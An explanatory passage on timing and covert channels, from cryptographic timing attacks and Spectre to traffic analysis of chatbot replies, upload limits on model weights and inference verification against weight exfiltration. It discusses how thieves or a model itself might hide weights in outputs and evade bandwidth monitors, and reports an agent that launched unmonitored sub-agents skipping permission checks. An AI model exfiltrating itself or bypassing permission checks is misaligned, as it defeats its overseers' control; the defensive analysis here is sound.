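Noise is a better defence if the secret changes before the attacker has enough measurements. Kocher noted that his attack fails completely against a system that picks a new key for each operation, because no two measurements involve the same key. A system that retires each key after a fixed number of operations limits the measurements an attacker can take of each one, and the defender can choose the noise level to match that limit.

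### Constant-time code and blinding

Constant-time code performs the same steps in the same time whatever the secret is. Kocher called this the most obvious remedy but warned that it is difficult. Carrying out the optional multiplication every time and discarding the unneeded results is not enough, because the squaring steps also vary in length. Brumley and Boneh added that a compiler may remove a dummy step because its result is never used.

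Another method is to let the program run normally and hold back each answer until a fixed time has passed. That time must be at least as long as the slowest possible operation, or the slow cases will still take visibly longer. Kocher pointed out that even then, someone sharing the machine may notice when the real work finishes, because the system becomes more responsive or uses less power.

Blinding leaves the running time variable but makes the variation useless to the attacker. To decrypt a message *g* with the secret exponent *d*, the server picks a random number *r* and multiplies *g* by r^e, where *e* is the public exponent. It then decrypts the product:

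(r^e × g)^d = r × g^d (mod N).

Dividing by *r* gives the correct answer. The attacker knows *g* but not *r*, so they cannot predict which steps will be slow. Blinding and random delay both use randomness, but a random delay is added to a time that still depends predictably on the secret, and the attacker can average the delay out. With blinding, averaging reveals only how long operations with that key generally take.

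Blinding defeated Brumley and Boneh's attack, and they report that it slows decryption by 2 to 10 per cent. OpenSSL already offered blinding as an option, but common web server software left it off. After their work, OpenSSL turned it on by default.

The protection requires a fresh, unpredictable *r* for each operation. It also leaves a small leak, since the average time still hints at how many bits of the key are 1. To hide this too, Kocher suggested adding a random multiple of a suitable number to the exponent, which changes its bits without changing the answer. Blinding protects an honest program from an observer, but he did not claim that it provably prevents timing attacks, because someone could deliberately build a Trojan horse, a calculating routine whose times reveal particular bits of the key.

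Constant-time code works only if the hardware takes the same time to run the same instructions whatever data they handle. On some processors, multiplication and division take longer for some numbers than for others. Reading from memory is also faster if the data is already in the cache, a small, fast store beside the processor. A program that uses a secret to select a table entry can therefore leak which entry it read.

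Programmers can avoid the instructions and memory accesses whose timing they know varies, but testing cannot easily confirm that they have found them all. When Brumley and Boneh added six do-nothing instructions to a test program, the later code shifted in memory and the timing difference for one bit of the key changed sign. They therefore warned developers against concluding from a failed attack that a program is safe, since a small later change might expose it.

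### Browser clocks after Spectre

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, disproved another assumption programmers had made, that a processor carries out only the instructions a program's logic calls for. To save time, a modern processor guesses which way a program's next decision will go and works ahead. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. An attacker can provoke a wrong guess that makes the processor read forbidden data, then work out what that data was by timing later memory accesses.

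This mattered especially for browsers, because web pages contain JavaScript programs that run on the visitor's machine. Browsers at the time often ran pages from different sites in one process with shared memory, so a malicious page could try to read another site's data.

The attack needs a clock precise enough to distinguish a cached access from an uncached one. V8's *A year with Spectre* (2019), an account by the developers of Chrome's JavaScript engine, says that the best clock browsers officially gave web pages was precise to a few microseconds, which engineers had thought too coarse. But an academic team had already studied which other clocks a page could obtain, and found some precise to nanoseconds. *On High Precision JavaScript Timers* (2021) names the team as Schwarz, Maurice, Gruss and Mangard and describes one of their clocks: one part of a page's program continuously increments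 a counter in shared memory, and another part reads it.

Browser makers responded by limiting the clocks. Chrome disabled shared memory on 5 January 2018 and made its official clock less precise (Chromium). Mozilla (2018) announced similar changes to Firefox. Later that year, a group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam disclosed GLitch, an attack that used another precise clock in the browser's interface to the graphics chip.

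The official clock also remained useful to attackers. Suppose that it ticks every 100 microseconds and the attacker wants to detect a difference of 0.1 microseconds between two operations. A tick is more likely to fall within the longer operation, by one chance in a thousand, and enough repetitions will reveal the difference. The averaging argument applies here too, with the coarseness of the clock as the noise. An attacker may also be able to enlarge the difference. If the operation runs a thousand times between two readings of the clock, the difference adds up to a whole tick. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) concluded that attackers can amplify these differences to any size, and treated this as the decisive argument against defences based on clocks.

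Aleph Security (2018) measured the practical effect of the coarser clocks and jitter (a small random error) that browsers had introduced. These changes seriously slowed the researchers' demonstration attack but did not prevent it, and they interfered with some legitimate web applications.

V8's developers also tried to stop the leaks at their source by changing how the engine translated JavaScript, but soon concluded that fixing every possible Spectre leak in software was infeasible. Chromium's developers turned to moving other sites' data out of the memory that the attacker's page can reach, which Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* describes as the most direct solution. Chrome does this with Site Isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes. By July 2018, Google had turned it on for 99 per cent of desktop users (Google, 2018).

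Site Isolation leaves the timing channel open, so a malicious page can still run the attack, but the memory it can read generally holds no other site's data. Google considered this protection strong enough that it planned to give web pages their precise clocks back, and Chrome restored shared memory wherever Site Isolation was on by default. By 2021, a page could use shared memory only if it was itself isolated from other sites' content.

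The separation had gaps. A site that includes a hostile program in its own pages remains exposed to it, and Chromium's developers did not know whether they could separate every web address rather than only every site. Running more processes also slowed the browser, which Google was still trying to improve. But the gaps concern which data shares a process, and unlike the coarser clocks, the separation does not weaken as the attacker collects more measurements.

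### Predictive mitigation

Some systems can neither make their running time constant nor move the secret elsewhere. For these, *Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a way to bound the total that leaks over a given running time. A mitigator sits between a program and the outside world, like the pump between Low and High. It holds the program's outputs and releases them on a timetable, for example one every millisecond. As long as the program keeps up, the timing of the outputs carries no information. If an output isn't ready on time, the mitigator switches to a slower timetable, for example by doubling the interval.

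An observer can therefore learn only when the misses occurred, and doubling the interval quickly makes them rare. In this version, *k* misses take at least

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 milliseconds,

so there can be at most log₂(T + 1) misses in *T* milliseconds. It takes at most log₂(T + 1) bits to say when each one happened. The total leak is then at most

(log₂(T + 1))² bits.

This comes to about 470 bits for one hour and about 1,200 for a year. A rate cap of 470 bits per hour would let through more than four million bits in a year.

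The bound lies between limiting a leak and eliminating it. The possible leak keeps growing, but so slowly that running the system for longer hardly matters. The capacity is zero, but short messages can still get through, as in Moskowitz and Kang's example. Because 470 bits is more than a 256-bit key, a Trojan horse that could choose when to miss might leak such a key within the bound. An honest program is very unlikely to leak so efficiently, because nobody is choosing its delays to encode the key.

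The mitigator delays outputs. In the doubling version, ten misses lengthen the interval between outputs from one millisecond to about a second. Askarov and colleagues described a class of mitigators, so a designer can choose a tighter bound by accepting a slower system.

### Streamed replies from language models

Chatbot services have a similar side channel in the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry a reply. The usual encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes to the text, so a packet's size reveals the text's length. When a service sends each token in its own packet, an eavesdropper can work out the length of every token.

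In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to turn sequences of token lengths back into text. The models accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55 per cent. Many different texts can fit the same lengths. By the paper's count, a sentence with two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has almost 800,000 possible completions. But assistants write in predictable ways and often open with stock phrases, which makes the right text easier to guess. When the models were trained on ordinary web text instead of text in the assistant's own style, their success rate on opening sentences fell from about 55 to 5 per cent.

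Weiss and colleagues recommended random padding, sending tokens in groups, or sending the whole response at once. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, quickly added padding to its service. Grouping had already unintentionally weakened the attack on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The attack succeeded on 18 per cent of opening sentences there, compared with 38 per cent in the browser version of ChatGPT.

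The later Whisper Leak attack looks only for the topic of a conversation and can also use the time between packets. McDonald and Bar Or scored their classifiers on a scale that combines how many of the target conversations they find with how many of their alarms are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and guessing scores about 50. Seventeen of the 28 models had scores above 98 per cent. The researchers then tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini:

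| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Filler packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this summary partly because the defences worked badly on it. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried, but it is not dependable. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent between four and five tokens at a time, and an eavesdropper was still projected to catch a fifth of the target conversations with them without a false alarm.

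A five-point drop in the attack's score can make a large practical difference. In the main experiment, the attack scored 98.6 per cent against GPT-4o mini when OpenAI hosted it and 93.4 per cent when Microsoft did. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic, the projections suggest that an eavesdropper could catch half of these conversations on OpenAI's version with no false alarms. On Microsoft's version, catching even a tenth of them would mean more than 40 false alarms for each correct one. Microsoft judged that padding removed the practical risk, which these figures make plausible for an eavesdropper searching through everyone's traffic.

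It is less reassuring for someone already under suspicion. An eavesdropper who watches that person over many conversations can combine the evidence, just as Kocher's attacker combined measurements. McDonald and Bar Or did not test this, but they expected it to strengthen the attack. They also found that their classifiers were still improving as they added training data. A score measured after padding therefore estimates what the classifiers of 2025 could do, and does not set an upper limit on the leak.

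Other attacks have recovered more information from defended traffic. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying chatbots and found full defences in only one. On medical and legal conversations, they identified topics with about 90 per cent accuracy and recovered around 70 per cent of the information in a conversation on average. They explained that most companies building on someone else's model cannot add padding themselves because it requires changes to the streaming protocol. Sending tokens in large groups would hide more but make the service unpleasant to use. OpenAI's programming documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, says that padding is on by default but that customers may turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

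Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements so far in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models running on their own server. A classifier identified which model was replying with 97.7 per cent accuracy. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes 3.32 bits, and they estimated that patterns in the bursts of data alone leaked 3.02 of those bits. Guessing the kind of task the user had set, such as coding or summarising, was harder. Accuracy was 67.4 per cent from the replies alone, on prompts the classifier had not seen before, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance.

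Light countermeasures again reduced the leak without eliminating it. Adding extra instructions around the user's prompt cut the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent, still far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. The benchmark also covered teams of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and divide a task between them. With every feature based on packet size removed, an eavesdropper could still identify the kind of task, out of ten, more than half the time from the rhythm of the agents' work, which padding packets cannot hide. These experiments favoured the eavesdropper, who recorded traffic close to its source and had to choose only from a known list of models and tasks, so accuracy on the open internet would probably be lower.

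To eliminate the leak, a service would have to send packets of equal size at a fixed rate, whatever the model was writing. McDonald and Bar Or say this protects strongly but significantly increases bandwidth use and delay. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) likewise found that defences trade security against responsiveness and bandwidth. Sending the whole reply at once removes the sequence of packets, but an observer can still see the reply's total length and how long it took. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which the number of tokens in a reply revealed private details such as the language of a translation. To hide the length and timing too, a service would have to pad every reply to the same length and send it after the same delay.

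Reusing stored calculations creates another timing leak. To save work, a service may keep its intermediate calculations for one customer's prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words. The reply to the second prompt then starts sooner, so a customer can test guesses about what others have written. *Mirage* (2026) reports that one such attack succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. It proposes a single defence policy, which was tested against three such attacks and cut this one's success rate to 0.2 per cent or less on all three models tested. On larger models, a slight timing difference remained for individual tokens, but it was too small to recover the complete text. Other defences stop customers from sharing stored calculations at all, which removes the channel but makes the service repeat the work for every customer.

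## Upload limits to protect model weights

Covert channels and timing leaks mostly threaten small secrets, such as encryption keys. The weights of a large AI model are much harder to move because they are so large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the company's model weights as "multi-terabyte", while a typical response from such a model is only a few thousand bytes of text. A company can therefore set an upload limit, also called an egress limit, that caps the data leaving its servers at about the amount its users need. A thief who has to send the weights over the same connection may then need a long time.

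Ryan Greenblatt made the case for upload limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, which studies how developers can keep control of AI systems they do not trust. An upload limit still works after other defences have failed. Even if attackers have taken over every server that runs the model, or the model itself is trying to get out, the weights still have to pass through a cable. A separate device can count the bits on that cable, which is much simpler than recognising an intruder.

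The strongest version of the proposal caps total uploads over the model's whole working life at less than the size of the weights. Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that developers could achieve this fairly cheaply, so that a thief would have to get past the building's physical security. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that compressing the model's output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He said he was not a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the idea, so these are informed guesses.

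### How much text a model sends out

Greenblatt was most uncertain about how much text a model generates over its lifetime compared with its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. He argued that the ratio is modest. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to spend a training budget, a developer gets the most capable model for its money by training it on about 20 tokens per parameter. A company that expected to process vastly more tokens in service than in training would do better to spend more on training a better model. He therefore expected at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in service as in training, and possibly fewer in service than in training. Most of the service tokens are also in users' prompts, which never have to leave the company's servers.

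If a model with *N* parameters processes 20*N* tokens in service and generates a tenth of them, it generates 2*N* tokens. At two bytes per token, this text fills 4*N* bytes, while the weights fill *N* bytes at one byte per parameter. Compressing the text to one bit per token would shrink it to a quarter of the size of the weights, so a cap on total uploads could be smaller than the weights. But if the model processes a hundred times as many tokens, the compressed text is 25 times as large as the weights.

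Greenblatt also made a rough estimate for GPT-6, which was then several years away. He assumed that GPT-4's weights took up about one terabyte (TB) and that each generation would be ten times larger, so GPT-6's would take up 100 TB. He then imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would fit into 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

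His figure for the text has held up better than his figure for the weights. By July 2025, Google's models were processing about a quadrillion tokens a month. If a tenth of those were output, the models produced the equivalent of his 8 billion books every eight months, although that total covers all of Google's models. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-6, but "multi-terabyte" weights suggest that leading models are much smaller than 100 TB. For a 5 TB model, the 10 TB of books would be twice the size of the weights.

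The figure of 0.1 bits per token was also a hope rather than a measurement. In an experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger trained small models to imitate the answers of larger ones and used them to compress those answers to less than one bit per token. Greenblatt thought that 0.1 was unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as his imagined GPT-6. A total cap below the size of the weights therefore looks impractical for the most heavily used models, but it may still suit a model that a company uses sparingly or only for its own research.

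The limit can help even when the outgoing text is several times larger than the weights, because attackers cannot easily use all of it. Most of it goes to real users, who would notice nonsense. The attackers would have to hide data inside normal-looking responses, which leaves room for far fewer bits, or generate a lot of fake traffic for a long time. Developers could also regularly reorder the numbers inside the model in ways that do not affect its output. Pieces copied on different days would not fit together unless the attackers undid each reordering.

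Some of a model's output never needs to be uploaded. If a model drafts several answers and picks the best, only that answer has to be sent out. Intermediate reasoning that users do not read can stay behind too, and it can make up much of what current models write. Greenblatt also suggested giving the company's own researchers computers next door to the model, with a separate limit on what leaves their building.

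### A data centre with one entrance

An upload limit protects the weights only if all outgoing data passes through it. Greenblatt sketched a building with thick concrete walls, a metal cage to block radio signals, and a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Once training has started, nothing leaves except people. Guards search and scan them on the way out, and staff work in groups of five, watching one another.

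Optical splitters on the outgoing cable feed several independent monitors, each counting the data sent. Some of the monitors could come from an unusual manufacturing process, in case someone has tampered with standard hardware. The monitors need no internet connection, because a person can read the total from a display. The outgoing cable should be physically unable to carry data quickly, so that sending out the weights would take a long time even if every monitor failed. Cables for incoming data could be built to work in only one direction.

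An upload limit that counts only the bits in messages misses the information carried by their timing, which is the kind of leak the pump was designed to reduce. Greenblatt expected that engineers could keep such side channels negligible, though perhaps only if the computers operating the cable were themselves secure. This is plausible for a file of several terabytes, because a slow channel would take centuries to transmit it.

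Another design, for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, keeps the weights in enclaves with a limit on outgoing bandwidth. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and data too large to send within the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. The limit protects the weights but makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data.

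### Anthropic's egress controls

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of a package of more than 100 security controls. Many of these were established practice, such as requiring a second person's approval before an employee can access the weights. Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), called the egress controls "more unique" and "experimental".

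The controls cap the upload rate, so the defence depends on detection. Anthropic plans for its security systems to detect the unusual bandwidth use a theft would cause and then block the traffic. It did not say that the limits were already low enough for this to work reliably, but it expected to reach that point "over time", even against an attacker who had compromised much of its systems.

Anthropic also reported an immediate benefit from working to limit outgoing data. Its engineers first had to find out how data was leaving, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Their findings supply part of the list of channels that Lampson doubted anyone could complete. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and described the egress controls as a step in that direction.

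The February 2026 risk report lists the controls first among ten notable measures and describes them as making large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". This is a modest claim, and the entry gives no figure for the limit or for how long a theft would take. Anthropic also placed some attackers outside the scope of its protections, including insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, and states that specifically target the company. These attackers are the most likely to get past the other defences, and an upload limit would be most valuable against them.

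Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. Upload limits are still among the ten controls, according to a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the upload limits have known gaps. States with new attack methods remain out of scope, and Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer can currently stop them. Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity at providers with uneven security and because thieves have more reason to go after the weights as it closes other ways of copying its models.

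### How many days a limit buys

Suppose a company sends out 1 TB of text a day and its model is also 1 TB. The upload limit must allow at least this much traffic, or about 93 million bits per second. Attackers who used the whole allowance could steal the weights in one day. This is the worst case for the defender, but it shows that the limit achieves little by itself.

The largest companies probably send out more than a terabyte a day. If a tenth of Google's tokens were output, its models produced nearly 7 TB a day in July 2025. A company can divide its traffic among several data centres and give each a lower limit. With ten data centres, a thief in one of them would need ten times as long to steal the weights. But every data centre that runs the model holds the same weights, so attackers who had broken into all ten could take a different part from each and finish in the original time. The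 Orange Book did not address this problem of combined channels.

Compressing the legitimate text allows a tighter limit. Greenblatt proposed using a weaker model, one whose theft would matter little, to predict what the strong model will write. A method called arithmetic coding then spends bits only where the prediction is poor. A token to which the weaker model gave probability *p* costs about

−log₂ *p* bits.

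A token to which the weaker model assigned a 95 per cent probability takes about 0.07 bits to send, while one assigned a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A copy of the weaker model on the inside of the limited connection compresses the strong model's response, and a copy on the outside makes the same predictions to recover the text.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. Two of the paper's five authors are at Anthropic. Using predictions from Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, they compressed text from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to 0.18 of its original size. They also trained small add-ons to the model, each on conversations about one kind of topic, such as code or creative writing. With the right add-on, the ratio fell to 0.09. In practice the system has to choose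 the add-on, and when it did so from the user's prompt alone, the ratio was 0.10.

They reached a compression ratio of about 0.03 on a different kind of text, with a method that changes the text. Claude Opus solved competition mathematics problems and then rewrote each solution as briefly as possible, keeping enough to infer the answer. The compressed rewrites were 0.039 times the size of the original solutions, or 0.034 times when the system made ten rewrites and kept the smallest.

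| Text | Method | Compressed size | Days to send out a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No compression | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot conversations | General model predicts the text | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Chatbot conversations | Model with an add-on for the topic | 0.09 | 11 |
| Competition mathematics | Short rewrite, then compression | 0.034 | 29 |

The low ratio in the last row is due in good part to the subject matter. Without rewriting, the mathematical solutions compressed to 0.073, compared with 0.18 for the chatbot conversations. Rewriting roughly halved the size of the solutions, so ordinary conversations would not necessarily shrink to 0.03. Even the ratio of 0.09 is more than one bit per token, over ten times what Greenblatt hoped for. The paper's title refers to a much more drastic method, in which the strong model only answers ten yes-or-no questions.

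The figures in days also hold only if the limit equals the average traffic. Traffic varies by hour, so a limit with no room for peaks would delay responses to users. If the limit is twice the average, the times in the table are halved.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that compression requires both copies of the weaker model to compute exactly the same probabilities. Small rounding differences between machines can make the copies disagree, and the rest of the response may then be decompressed incorrectly. Rewriting is riskier because users no longer receive what the strong model wrote. Selecting the most compressible answers barely affected accuracy on the mathematics and coding tests, but the experiments did not measure whether explanations became less clear.

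Users also expect to see a response as the model writes it, but sending it in many small messages would waste bandwidth on labels. Greenblatt suggested grouping about 128 conversations and sending the next ten or so tokens of each together. At his optimistic rate, such a message would contain about 100 bits of text, with a label of 8 or 16 bits.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

The value of a delay depends on whether anyone notices the theft and how quickly they can stop it. A fast theft is over before the defenders can react, even if an alarm goes off at the start. An intermediate theft lasts long enough for the defenders to stop it if an alarm goes off, but it will probably finish without setting one off. A slow theft lasts so long that somebody will probably notice it before it finishes.

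Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for the chance of getting away with it. If the defenders have a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day and the theft takes *T* days, it finishes unseen with probability

(1 − p)^T.

If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of detecting a theft each day, a one-day theft goes undetected 99 per cent of the time and a 200-day theft about 13 per cent of the time. The 11-day theft in the table would succeed 89 per cent of the time, and the 29-day theft 74 per cent. Compression alone can therefore turn a fast theft into an intermediate one, but not into a slow one. To catch 99 per cent of thefts at this rate of detection, defenders would have to make each one last about 458 days.

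Better monitoring makes a larger difference. If the daily chance of detection rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the 29-day theft succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time. The one-day theft still succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so better monitoring helps little without the upload limit.

Defenders can also lengthen the theft by restricting what the attackers can do with the traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that the company inspects outgoing data and blocks anything that does not look like a normal response. The attackers then have to hide the weights in responses to accounts that they control, and the theft takes

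T = S/(E × N × s) days.

Here *S* is the number of bits the attackers need, *E* the number each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts, and *s* the share of the received bits that can carry hidden data. The company can reduce *E* by limiting each account's use and *N* by checking who its customers are. It can reduce *s* by rerunning some of the model's outputs on a trusted machine to look for hidden data. If hidden data can make up at most 0.5% of the 1 TB sent each day, stealing the 1 TB model takes at least 200 days, even if the company doesn't compress the legitimate text.

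The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but it depends on how the attackers behave. If they used the whole limit for a day, every user would stop receiving responses, and the company would notice within minutes. If they used less, they would be harder to spot but would need more time. Without an upload limit, they could avoid this trade-off by sending everything in a single burst.

The value of *p* is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can measure how often quiet thefts go unnoticed. An incident at Anthropic is a reason to be cautious about assuming a high value. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and none of them were monitored. Staff found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number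 of jobs, apparently by mistake. A data leak would not have drawn attention in the same way. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents.

If an alarm goes off halfway through the theft of a model's weights, the defenders have probably still protected most of the model's value. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model, unlike most of an encryption key, is worth far less than the whole.

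### Smaller files and other ways out

The argument depends on *S* being large, but *S* is not fixed. Brown and colleagues found that attackers could compress model weights far more than defenders had assumed, and any reduction in *S* shortens the theft in proportion. If attackers needed only a tenth as many bits, a 200-day theft would take 20 days, and its chance of going undetected would rise from 13 to 82 per cent. A developer who bases an upload limit on the size of the file on disk may therefore overestimate how long a theft would take.

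Brown and colleagues also tested defences, including ways to make weights harder to compress. They thought the most promising was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that lets the owner prove where a stolen copy came from. Watermarking takes few resources and is reasonably robust. It may help to trace whoever stole the weights, but it does not prevent the theft.

An upload limit is a poor defence for small files, and some valuable models are small. Many organisations train an add-on for a model that anyone can download, like the topic add-ons that improved compression. Only the add-on is secret, and it may take up just 10 to 200 megabytes. If the limit matches a team's normal traffic of about 0.7 gigabytes a day, a thief using the whole allowance could take the add-on in between 20 minutes and seven hours. Compressing the team's traffic tenfold would allow a lower limit, but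 the theft would still take only between three and a half hours and three days.

The limit also has to be looser for services that produce more than text. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day (5,000 words, or about 30 kilobytes). They also consider users who receive half an hour of speech a day. At 64,000 bits per second, the rate of a traditional digital phone call, that is over 14 megabytes, nearly 500 times as much. Images and video add more. The calculations for text are therefore of little use for a company that serves all of these from the same computers.

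A developer's other secrets are small too. The source code for training a model would fit within any upload limit that leaves room for users' traffic, and so would the data competitors need for distillation, which means training their own model on another model's responses. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, a negligible amount of data compared with the weights. The transcripts also leave as ordinary responses to paying customers, so a limit on total traffic would not distinguish them from other responses. Distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original, but a competitor may be satisfied with that.

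Attackers who control the servers may not need to move the weights. Greenblatt noted that they could run the model where it is, without the company's monitoring, and send out only its answers. He considered this much less bad than losing the weights, because the company can end it by regaining control of its computers, but the attackers could still do serious harm before then. Attackers could also try to train a smaller copy inside the data centre and take that instead. He thought this would be hard to hide, since it would occupy many processors for a long time.

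An upload limit does not prevent physical theft. Someone could still drill through a wall, smuggle out a storage device, or hide equipment in the building during construction. Greenblatt did not claim otherwise, but he considered it a major gain to force thieves to come to the building.

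## Checking model outputs to shrink what can be hidden in them

Any upload limit has to let the model's answers through, so attackers who control a server can hide stolen data in those answers by changing some of the words. The company can reduce how much data gets out this way, but it cannot stop it completely while the service is running.

One simple defence is to block text to which the model assigns a low probability. This stops an attacker from sending long strings of numbers, but most questions have many good answers, and a careful attacker can hide data by choosing among them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check, called inference verification, that removes most of this choice. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. To verify it, the company runs the same prompt again on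 a machine it trusts and checks that the server sent what the model should have written.

### The token that the seed prescribes

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so a second run normally produces different text. The randomness comes from a seed, a number from which the program calculates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. If the company fixes the seed in advance, the model, the prompt and the seed together determine every token.

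In one common method, the model gives each possible token *i* a score *l*ᵢ, and the program adds a number *g*ᵢ that it calculates from the seed. The server should send the token Y* with the highest total:

Y* = the token *i* with the largest value of *l*ᵢ/T + *g*ᵢ.

The setting T, known as the temperature, controls how much the random numbers matter. The check then has four steps:

1. A logging system records each prompt and response, along with the seed and the version of the model.
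2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each one and compares every token in the response with the one the seed prescribes.
4. If there are too many mismatches, the security team investigates.

The verification server feeds the whole recorded response through the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position and is typically three to ten times faster than writing the response again word by word. This also prevents one mismatch from spoiling the rest of the comparison. If the server wrote its own response, a single different word would soon lead to differences in everything that followed.

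Fixing the seed makes the check much harder to evade than a test of whether the text looks typical of the model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran models with less precise arithmetic and adjusted the temperature until the text was, on average, as probable as the correct model's. A detector that used only this average did little better than chance, but the fixed-seed check still worked.

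The check also finds ordinary faults, so companies have a reason to run it even if they think theft is unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

### Why honest servers produce mismatches

When the server and the verifier both ran the correct model, Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched. The rest differed because of rounding, which happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of a machine that keeps three digits, so it stores the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because every addition can round, the order of the additions can affect the total. On a real computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

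A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The rounding in the calculations for one user's response therefore depends on how busy the server was. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different responses, even though the model always picked its top-scoring token.

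These differences are tiny and only matter when two tokens are almost tied for the highest total, because rounding can then put the wrong one ahead. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often tokens from honest servers failed to match at different gaps between the top two tokens. Roughly 10 to 40 per cent did not match when the gap was smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent when it was widest.

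Attackers can hide data in this noise. If rounding could have produced either of two tokens, the verifier has to accept both, and the choice between them can carry one bit. A choice among *k* acceptable tokens can carry log₂ *k* bits, which is zero if only one token is acceptable. The number of near-ties that arise honestly therefore limits how small a leak this kind of check can detect. The defender has to average out the noise here, as the attacker did in the timing attacks.

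### How much can pass the check

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game. An attacker on the server receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and writes a response. A checking program called the warden then either flags the response, in which case the attacker loses, or lets it through to an accomplice outside, who tries to recover the whole string from it. A blind guess would succeed with probability 1/2ⁿ.

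Suppose the warden would let through *M* different responses to this prompt and seed. The accomplice can then receive at most *M* different messages, so

chance of success ≤ M/2ⁿ.

In other words, a response that passes the check carries at most log₂ *M* bits, however clever the attackers are. The bound rests on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The responses are the only way out, so the attackers cannot also use timing or another side channel.
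- The verification server runs the right code, and the attackers cannot tamper with it.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The attackers cannot predict which responses the company will check.
- Every response answers a request that somebody actually sent.
- The attackers cannot choose or influence the seed.

The last assumption matters because attackers who controlled the seed could influence the text without causing any mismatches. The paper is inconsistent about this, since its main threat model lets outsiders set the seeds for their own queries, while an appendix assumes that no attacker can.

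Rinberg and colleagues measured the bound in practice by counting the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position and adding up the logarithms of those counts. They tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The company can tighten the bound by accepting fewer tokens, but it will then flag more honestly generated ones.

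For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the possible leak fell below 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity. An attacker who could send any token in the model's vocabulary could leak about 16 bits per token, so this limit leaves less than 0.08 bits. For the earlier example of a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text a day, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

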